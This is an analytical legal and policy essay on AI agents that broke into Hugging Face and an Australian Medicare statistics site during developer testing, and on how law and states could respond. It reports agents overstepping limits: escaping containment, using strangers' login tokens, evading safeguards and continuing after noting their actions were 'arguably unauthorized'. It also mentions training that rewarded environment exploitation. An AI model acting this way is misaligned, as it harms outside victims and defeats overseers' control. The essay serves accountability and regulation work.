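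The companies shared a habit of not reviewing their records. Anthropic found its three break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to read through its own. This custom is deficient because each developer could have checked its records at any time, while the people at risk had no access to them.

There was hardly any custom to follow on disclosure. After the wiki story, OpenAI said that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The lack of a standard is a fair excuse for not publishing every odd thing a model does in training, but nobody needs an AI standard to know that they should tell a website's owner about a break-in.

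The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) gives a more forgiving account. It compares the attack with the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that disabled about 6,000 computers and led to the first computer emergency team. It argues that complex systems will always have accidents, so governments should build the capacity to respond to them instead of banning kinds of experiment. The essay argues persuasively for learning from accidents, but calling an accident normal doesn't show that nobody was careless. A Cornell University commission found that the student had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences, even though his profession had no clear rules on security.

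### Unintended, minor and disclosed

OpenAI's defence of its conduct in Australia comes to three points: it didn't intend the break-ins, they did little harm, and it reported them.

The first is true, but negligence does not require intention. Dana McKay of RMIT University calls the word "misaligned" disingenuous, because developers build these models to overcome obstacles. OpenAI's own findings partly support her. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the company's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. OpenAI had designed those rewards, though it learned this about them only when it looked back.

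The second point is fair for Medicare but much less so for Hugging Face. On the third, OpenAI did report a breach that Australia might never have found, and it sent an executive to answer questions about it. A rule that punished honest reports more harshly than silence would discourage companies from searching their records. But Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had good reason to complain that the company took "way too long", and the wiki affair weakens its claim to openness. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote to OpenAI that its agents' attempts to evade safeguards were more extensive than it had disclosed.

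On the evidence so far, the June break-in is the hardest of these failures to call negligent, because the clearest warnings came later. Resuming the hacking tests on 7 July, after agents had taken over an internal service, is much harder to defend. The late notice to Australia was careless by any standard, since by August the company knew what its agents could do and had shown in July that it could warn a victim the same day.

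### Why computer-crime law fits badly

Walsh wants Australia to prosecute. The obvious offence is unauthorised access to restricted data, but it requires a guilty state of mind. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, told Information Age that an AI agent has no legal personality and so can't have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company behind the agent had the intent or knowledge. Hattie expects that to be very difficult when the operator didn't direct or foresee what the agent did.

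During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent's records described its actions as "arguably unauthorized", and it continued. If an employee had written that, prosecutors would have had strong evidence of a crime. But a program's output is not a person's state of mind, and it proves nothing about what anyone at OpenAI knew that day.

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has the same difficulty. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that its provision on recklessness could offer a way round this, because a company that disables safeguards on a model built to find security flaws, and leaves it some outside connection, may be consciously ignoring a known risk. They also cite two earlier cases. In one, an appeal court upheld the conviction of the student who wrote the Morris worm, although the worm spread without further instructions. In the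 other, a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote update that accidentally damaged cars.

The provision is too narrow to support this argument. It covers a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and thereby recklessly causes damage, so recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access. The student wrote his worm to enter other people's machines, and Porsche meant to send its update to the cars, but nobody at OpenAI intended an agent to enter Hugging Face's servers or run commands on the Medicare site. The victims' right to sue under the same law depends on a violation, so it has the same weakness.

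Stretching intent to cover these cases would be a mistake, because it would also cover a student whose harmless program ended up somewhere unexpected. Zick thinks negligence fits better, since OpenAI chose to disable safeguards in an environment that proved insecure, and an uninvolved company was harmed. Where the harm is too small or too hard to value for a lawsuit, legislators could penalise the failure to contain a test or report a breach, without requiring proof that anyone intended to hack anything.

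Criminal law may still matter in the next case, because a developer that reconnected a test after being told its agents were attacking outsiders would find it harder to deny knowledge. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record who approved each reduction in safeguards and why, as a defence against claims of recklessness. These records would also help victims if the reasons were poor.

### What the developers changed

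OpenAI announced the most detailed changes.

- **Containment:** risky code must run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, with no direct route to the internet.
- **Monitoring:** automated monitors now read agents' reasoning and actions during the training and testing of its frontier models, and aim to notify staff within 30 minutes.
- **Stopping:** if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
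- **Notice:** the company will tell affected organisations immediately and keep them informed. It is also checking its records back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

These measures are evidence of what is practicable, although one company's promises don't make an industry standard and some of the measures, such as a tool for halting tests across the whole company, were still in development in August. A competitor that lets an agent break into a foreign ministry's computers next year can't claim that nobody had thought of monitoring it, and OpenAI would have to explain any departure from its own rules.

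The list should not become a safe harbour, because it may already be insufficient. In September OpenAI paused training and tool use for its top models after an agent got past its internet restrictions. The company also held back a version of Astra that had failed its safety evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. Monitoring an agent's reasoning works only while people can follow that reasoning, and Blumenthal alleges that changes at OpenAI have made Astra harder to audit.

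A court or regulator should therefore ask what the measures achieve rather than whether a developer copied them. No single failure should let an agent escape, somebody should notice quickly if one does, and that person should be able to stop it and warn whoever it reached.

Smaller developers may not be able to afford round-the-clock monitoring, but they can run fewer agents at a time or keep them offline. If a developer can't afford to monitor an agent that could break into other people's systems, it shouldn't connect the agent to those systems.

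## Australia's response and what an injured state can do

No Australian law required OpenAI to report that its agent had broken into the Medicare statistics site. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to report such breaches and that they would welcome a law requiring them to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

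Australia's existing reporting duties fall mainly on victims. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious attacks on their own systems, within 12 hours in the worst cases, and many businesses must report a ransom payment within 72 hours. These duties don't help when the victim hasn't noticed the attack, as happened with Services Australia.

### What the government announced

On 10 November the government published and accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned in September. It did not publish the review itself. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, Information Age reports.

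Accepting the third, fourth and eighth recommendations would not commit the government to passing a law, because they only require it to consider or explore changes. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third, under which the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that covers misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Under the fourth, it would explore protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, and under the eighth, officials would consider changes to the criminal law.

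Ministers made a firmer promise the same day. They plan to put six duties on frontier AI companies, which Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation of the models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
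- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The government expects to introduce the bill in 2027. It has not yet said which companies the bill would cover, what would count as an incident, how large the penalties would be or whether directors would have to pay them.

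The words "every stage of development" matter most for a case like Medicare. If the drafters keep them, the Australian duty would clearly cover an agent still in training, whereas the European Union's AI Act may not.

The word "rapidly" needs a specific time limit, because a company that spent a month checking the facts, as OpenAI did, could argue that a month was rapid in the circumstances. A limit of a few days would rule out that argument.

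### What the parliamentary committee added

Parliament had appointed a committee on AI on 20 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The committee sent the prime minister a letter of early advice in October, and each of the six duties matches a recommendation in it. The committee's final report appeared about three weeks after the government's announcement, and its 46 recommendations do not change the law either.

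According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee wants independent evaluators to work inside the laboratories with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. Outside testers usually see a model when it is nearly finished. An evaluator working inside OpenAI in May might have noticed agents using strangers' login tokens and asked what else the agents were doing.

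Most of the laboratories are in the United States, where an Australian regulator cannot enter them at will. The committee suggests that companies training models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. It also recommends clear deadlines for reporting incidents and limits on how regulators can use what companies report.

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people to do this work would come from. Evaluators would be hard to recruit because they need much the same skills as the laboratory's researchers and could probably earn more working there.

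### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Australia's existing hacking offences require a guilty state of mind, which a prosecutor would struggle to prove when an agent acted without instructions. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, wants to remove any argument "that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime involving Medicare and had not opened an investigation.

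The review suggests two possible reforms. One is criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulatory rules. The other is a separate offence of failing to prevent harm. According to Information Age, a company would commit this offence if:

1. it was responsible for developing an AI model;
2. the model engaged in harmful conduct;
3. the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

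On this wording, nobody would have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm or knew about it.

Britain has used this kind of offence against companies since the Bribery Act 2010. A company is guilty if an employee, agent or anyone else acting for it pays a bribe to win business or an advantage for the company. It has a defence if it proves it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. Since September 2025 a similar offence has applied to large organisations when people acting for them commit fraud to benefit the organisation or its clients. The organisation has a defence if it had whatever procedures were reasonable in all the circumstances, which may sometimes be none. Australia has had an offence of failing to prevent the bribery of foreign officials since 2024, also with an "adequate procedures" defence.

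A House of Lords committee concluded in 2019 that "adequate" was not meant to require more than what was reasonable in the circumstances. The word sounds stricter than that, because procedures that failed to stop a bribe hardly seem adequate. "Reasonable" is clearer, and it suits AI better because an agent may escape even from a carefully run test.

The British offences can't be copied directly for AI because they start from a crime committed by a person, and a model can't commit a crime. Parliament would have to define harmful conduct by what the model did, for example entering or damaging a computer in a way that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately. Without a limit like this, the offence might cover a chatbot that gave somebody bad advice. The British offences also require that the person meant to benefit the organisation or, for fraud, its clients, a test that makes no sense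 for a program.

British law also differs in requiring the company to prove that its procedures were good enough. The Australian wording makes the lack of reasonable steps part of the offence, so prosecutors might have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, mostly from the company's own records. The British rule would work better because the developer knows what it did and has the logs. It weakens the presumption of innocence, but the defendant is a company, which can't go to prison.

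**Reasonable steps** would have to be specific enough for engineers to know in advance what the law expects. For an agent that can reach outside systems, they should include at least:

- a written assessment, before the run, of what the agent can do and which systems it could reach;
- no more access to outside systems than the task needs;
- monitoring for as long as the agent is running, by someone with the power to stop it;
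- a review of earlier incidents, and changes to the test that reflect what the review found.

More capable agents would need stricter versions of each, and having a written policy should not be enough if nobody followed it.

When a developer has published a model's weights, a court should look at what the developer did before release. A second company that retrains the model to attack computers should count as a developer too. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, argues that developers are too free to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, and that responsibility should rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Dividing responsibility between the two companies would follow that principle.

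Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June break-in would have breached the proposed laws. A conviction under them would have been uncertain, because OpenAI's clearest warnings came after the break-in. A new offence would not apply to past conduct. A similar break-in in 2028 would be much easier to prosecute if the offence existed by then.

### Prosecution, lawsuits and market access

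A new offence could cover conduct abroad that has results in Australia, as Australia's computer offences already do. But the police would need American help to get records from a company in California, and American courts do not collect foreign fines. A fine would therefore work only against a company with money or business in Australia.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh argues that AI companies are so rich that it is almost impossible to fine them enough, and he wants their leaders to be criminally liable, according to Guardian reporting that Bot Mutiny relays. Fines based on worldwide turnover would meet part of his objection. Executives would certainly take the threat of prosecution seriously, but a country normally extradites people only for conduct that is also a crime under its own law. The United States has no equivalent offence, so an executive who stayed there could avoid trial.

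The government could also sue OpenAI for what it spent on investigating and repairing the site. In American courts, though, any claimant finds it hard to recover losses that involve no physical damage. OpenAI could also point out that Services Australia had left a flaw in the site unrepaired, and courts often reduce damages if the victim was careless too. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* describes the site as an older portal and reports that officials must now check systems across government by March 2027. A lawsuit would make more sense after a serious attack, such as one that stopped Medicare from paying patients, partly because suing would let the government demand OpenAI's records.

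Australia can best enforce these duties through conditions on market access. The ministers' statement, quoted by iTnews, says the duties will apply to "all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia". A regulator enforcing such a condition would not have to prove harm, causation or anyone's state of mind. If a company refused to let evaluators in, the regulator could stop it selling its models in Australia, wherever it had trained them. The regulator would need a power to suspend sales, which the government has not yet announced.

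A company can also use access to put pressure on a government. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week because it objected to a bill that would have made it pay publishers. It restored the news after the government agreed to amend the bill. An AI developer could keep its best model out of Australia, which would deprive hospitals and banks of a tool for finding flaws in their systems. The US government could also block access without the developer's agreement, as it did for users of Anthropic's models in June.

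Australia hopes to persuade developers to train models there, which the government believes would give it more "access and influence", according to Information Age. The committee wants Australian agencies to have early access to models trained in the country. The approach might work, since an Australian regulator can inspect a laboratory in Sydney much more easily than one in San Francisco. But a government that depends on a company's investment may be reluctant to punish that company.

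A diplomatic protest is much easier to make. Albanese raised the break-in with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but a complaint to a company does not put its government on notice. A formal note to the US government would, and Australia could use it to ask which agency supervises such tests and what that agency intends to do. The US government would not have to answer. Allies also tend to avoid open quarrels, and Australia relies on the United States for its defence. The note would still be useful as evidence in a later claim.

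### A claim against the United States

If Australia went further and claimed that the United States had broken international law by failing to supervise OpenAI, it would have to establish each of the following points.

Because lawyers dispute whether a general duty covers digital harm, Australia would rely on both the *Corfu Channel* duty and the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm. But copying aggregate statistics and some internal files probably doesn't count as significant harm. Australia could claim in its own right because the agent entered a government site. If the victim had been a private clinic, Australia would be taking up the clinic's claim, and the clinic would normally have to try the American courts first.

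**Knowledge** would be hard to show for June, because OpenAI had not yet told the public that its agents were escaping, and nothing suggests that it had told the US government. It would be much easier to show for a break-in after OpenAI's July announcement about Hugging Face, and easier still after Australia's complaints.

**Breach.** Australia would have to identify the reasonable measures the United States had failed to take. It could argue that no federal law specifically required developers to contain and monitor agents under test, although the June order against Anthropic showed that the federal government could stop a model. The United States could point to California's disclosure law and to voluntary testing of models by federal experts. It could not blame state governments for any gaps, because under international law a country is responsible for the conduct of its states and provinces.

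**Causation.** In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice awarded Bosnia no money because Bosnia had not shown with sufficient certainty that Serbia could have prevented the killings if it had tried. For compensation, Australia would likewise need evidence that a particular rule would have stopped the agent. OpenAI's statements about its new monitoring provide some evidence of this for the Hugging Face attack, but none for Medicare.

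The International Court of Justice could hear Australia's case only if the United States agreed to it, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the mid-1980s, after Nicaragua had sued it. Canada agreed to arbitrate over the Trail smelter, but the United States would have little reason to agree to this case. Australia could not sue in its own courts either, since countries are generally immune from claims of this kind in each other's courts.

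Australia could instead ask the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion on what states owe each other when they host AI developers. A majority can make the request even if the United States objects. The opinion would not bind states or award money, and the one on climate change took more than two years. But an opinion on AI would settle some of the dispute about the duty, which would help later claimants.

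On the known facts, a claim over Medicare would probably fail the harm and knowledge requirements even if the United States agreed to go to court. Australia would have a much better case if an agent disabled Medicare's payments next year and the United States had done nothing in the meantime.

### Countermeasures and reparation

A state that can't take its case to court may still act on its own. It can always respond with retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful acts such as ending voluntary cooperation or choosing another supplier when a government contract with OpenAI expires. It does not need to prove that anyone broke the law to do this.

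A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, which an injured state takes to make another state comply with international law. Australia might, for example, suspend a tariff concession that it owes the United States under their free-trade agreement, until Washington required developers to monitor their agents. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set strict conditions:

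- the other state must actually have committed a breach;
- the injured state must first call on it to comply, and normally give notice of the countermeasure and offer to negotiate;
- the measure must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible;
- it must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights;
- it must end once the other state complies.

A state that takes countermeasures risks being wrong about the breach. If the United States had not broken any duty, Australia's countermeasures would themselves be unlawful. Countermeasures over Medicare would be reckless because the duty is in dispute and the harm is so small. The United States could also do far more damage to Australian trade than Australia could do in return.

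Hacking back into OpenAI's computers would be worse, because it could disrupt thousands of innocent customers. If an agent were still attacking, the victim should block it and call the developer, which can stop its own agent much faster than any foreign government could.

The United States would have to end the breach and make reparation if it accepted responsibility or a court found against it. The injured state could ask it to make sure OpenAI deleted the copied files (restitution), to pay for the investigation and repairs (compensation), and to acknowledge the wrong or apologise (satisfaction). The compensation might be small. In 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica about $379,000 for unlawful work in a border wetland, including about $236,000 for Costa Rica's expenses in responding to it.

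A responsible state may also have to give assurances that the breach won't happen again. These would matter more to Australia than compensation. An American law requiring developers to contain their agents would protect every other country as well.

### Countries with less leverage

A developer might not miss the revenue from Fiji, so Fiji can't expect developers to accept its own evaluators. It could instead require any developer selling there to send it the incident reports the developer sends to Australia or the European Union about models also used in Fiji. Complying would take only an e-mail, and refusing would look bad.

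Small countries can also set conditions together. A group of Pacific or Caribbean states could adopt one set of rules and share one office to receive the reports. Australia could help by legally requiring its regulator to pass serious warnings on to any country likely to be affected.

A state can also block a product, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok. But blocking doesn't stop an agent that breaks in from abroad, since the agent's developer doesn't need customers in the country.

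Each state has one vote in the General Assembly. Vanuatu, with roughly 300,000 people, led the campaign for the climate opinion. Countries that own no frontier models hold a large majority of the votes, and they have the most to gain from an opinion on AI.

### Help from international bodies

The UN Security Council could not enforce anything against the United States, which has a veto, but other parts of the UN could help. Since 2024 the UN has kept a directory of officials whom governments can call about a cyber incident, and governments could also use it for incidents involving AI agents. The UN's scientific panel on AI has no power to inspect laboratories, but it could report on how often agents escape and which precautions work. That would make it harder for any government to say it didn't know these things.

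The network of AI safety institutes has technical staff, which diplomats lack. Australia, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the United States are among its founding members, and the institutes have already tested models together. Their access to models is not assured, however. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* notes that even the respected British institute depends on voluntary cooperation from developers. If Australia relied on the network to evaluate American laboratories, the US government could tell its own institute not to share the results. Australia should make developers agree, as a condition of market access, that evaluators may report serious dangers directly to the Australian regulator.

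The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Most frontier developers are in those two countries, so their governments are likely to hear of an accident first. But the channel gives other countries no right to be told, and each side may prefer to keep its own accidents secret. The two governments could promise to warn any state likely to be affected, as the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires after a radiation leak.

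A treaty could give every state that right. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) devotes a chapter to international leadership, and the committee has called for a convention to set global rules. It also wants a British regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing. Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, said her country had helped to shape international rules on nonproliferation and online safety, and that "with artificial intelligence, we intend to do it again" (Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns*). A short treaty on notice would be the easiest to start with. States agreed on one for nuclear accidents soon after Chernobyl. A treaty on how safe a model must be would be harder because it would force states to settle questions their own experts still dispute.

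### Innovation, fragmentation and silence

Developers may say that strict rules will delay useful models or keep them out of Australia. The risk is real for a fairly small market, especially if its regulator demands tests that no other country requires. Incident reports take little work by comparison, and the two companies most involved have said they would welcome a law on them. Independent evaluation takes more work, but Australia could accept a good evaluation from another country instead of repeating it. The duties would apply only to frontier developers, so a small firm in Brisbane that builds an app on somebody else's model should be unaffected.

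A related worry is that every country will write different rules. If an agent broke into computers in several places, its developer could already have to report to the European Union, California and, from January 2027, New York, with different deadlines and definitions. A fourth set of rules would take up staff time just when engineers should be stopping the agent. Governments could largely solve this by accepting the same form, filed by the shortest deadline. The committee recommends following international standards where appropriate. Some differences are worth keeping, because developers are not the only ones with an interest in the rules, and a single weak standard would mainly suit them.

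The most difficult objection is that punishment encourages companies to stay silent. A company that expects a prosecution may search its records less carefully. The British case of Skansen Interiors gives it some reason to worry. Skansen, a small refurbishment firm, told the police about bribes its former managers had paid, and in 2018 a jury convicted the firm of failing to prevent them.

The committee would limit how regulators can use reports. When the law requires a company to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, regulators could not impose penalties based on that information. They could still investigate independently and impose a penalty based on what they found. In the Medicare case, the regulator could not have used OpenAI's e-mail as evidence for a fine, but it could have demanded the agent's logs. Australian law already has a similar rule. The act that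 set up the Cyber Incident Review Board (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) has a section on whether courts may admit information that companies give to the board.

Piper Alderman explains that the early advice in October concerned information that companies volunteered. Extending the protection to compulsory reports is harder to justify, because a company shouldn't need a reward for obeying the law. The best reason to extend it is that, without it, a frightened company will report as little and as late as it can. The government has not yet said whether the bill will include such protection.

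Any protection for reporting incidents should not cover a report that is late or misleading, such as one that wrongly says there is no evidence that an agent accessed credentials. It also should not prevent victims from using the reported facts to claim compensation, or the regulator from using them to stop a dangerous test. The penalty for hiding an incident should be heavier than the penalty for the incident. A company would then have good reason to report, particularly if an embedded evaluator might find the same logs.
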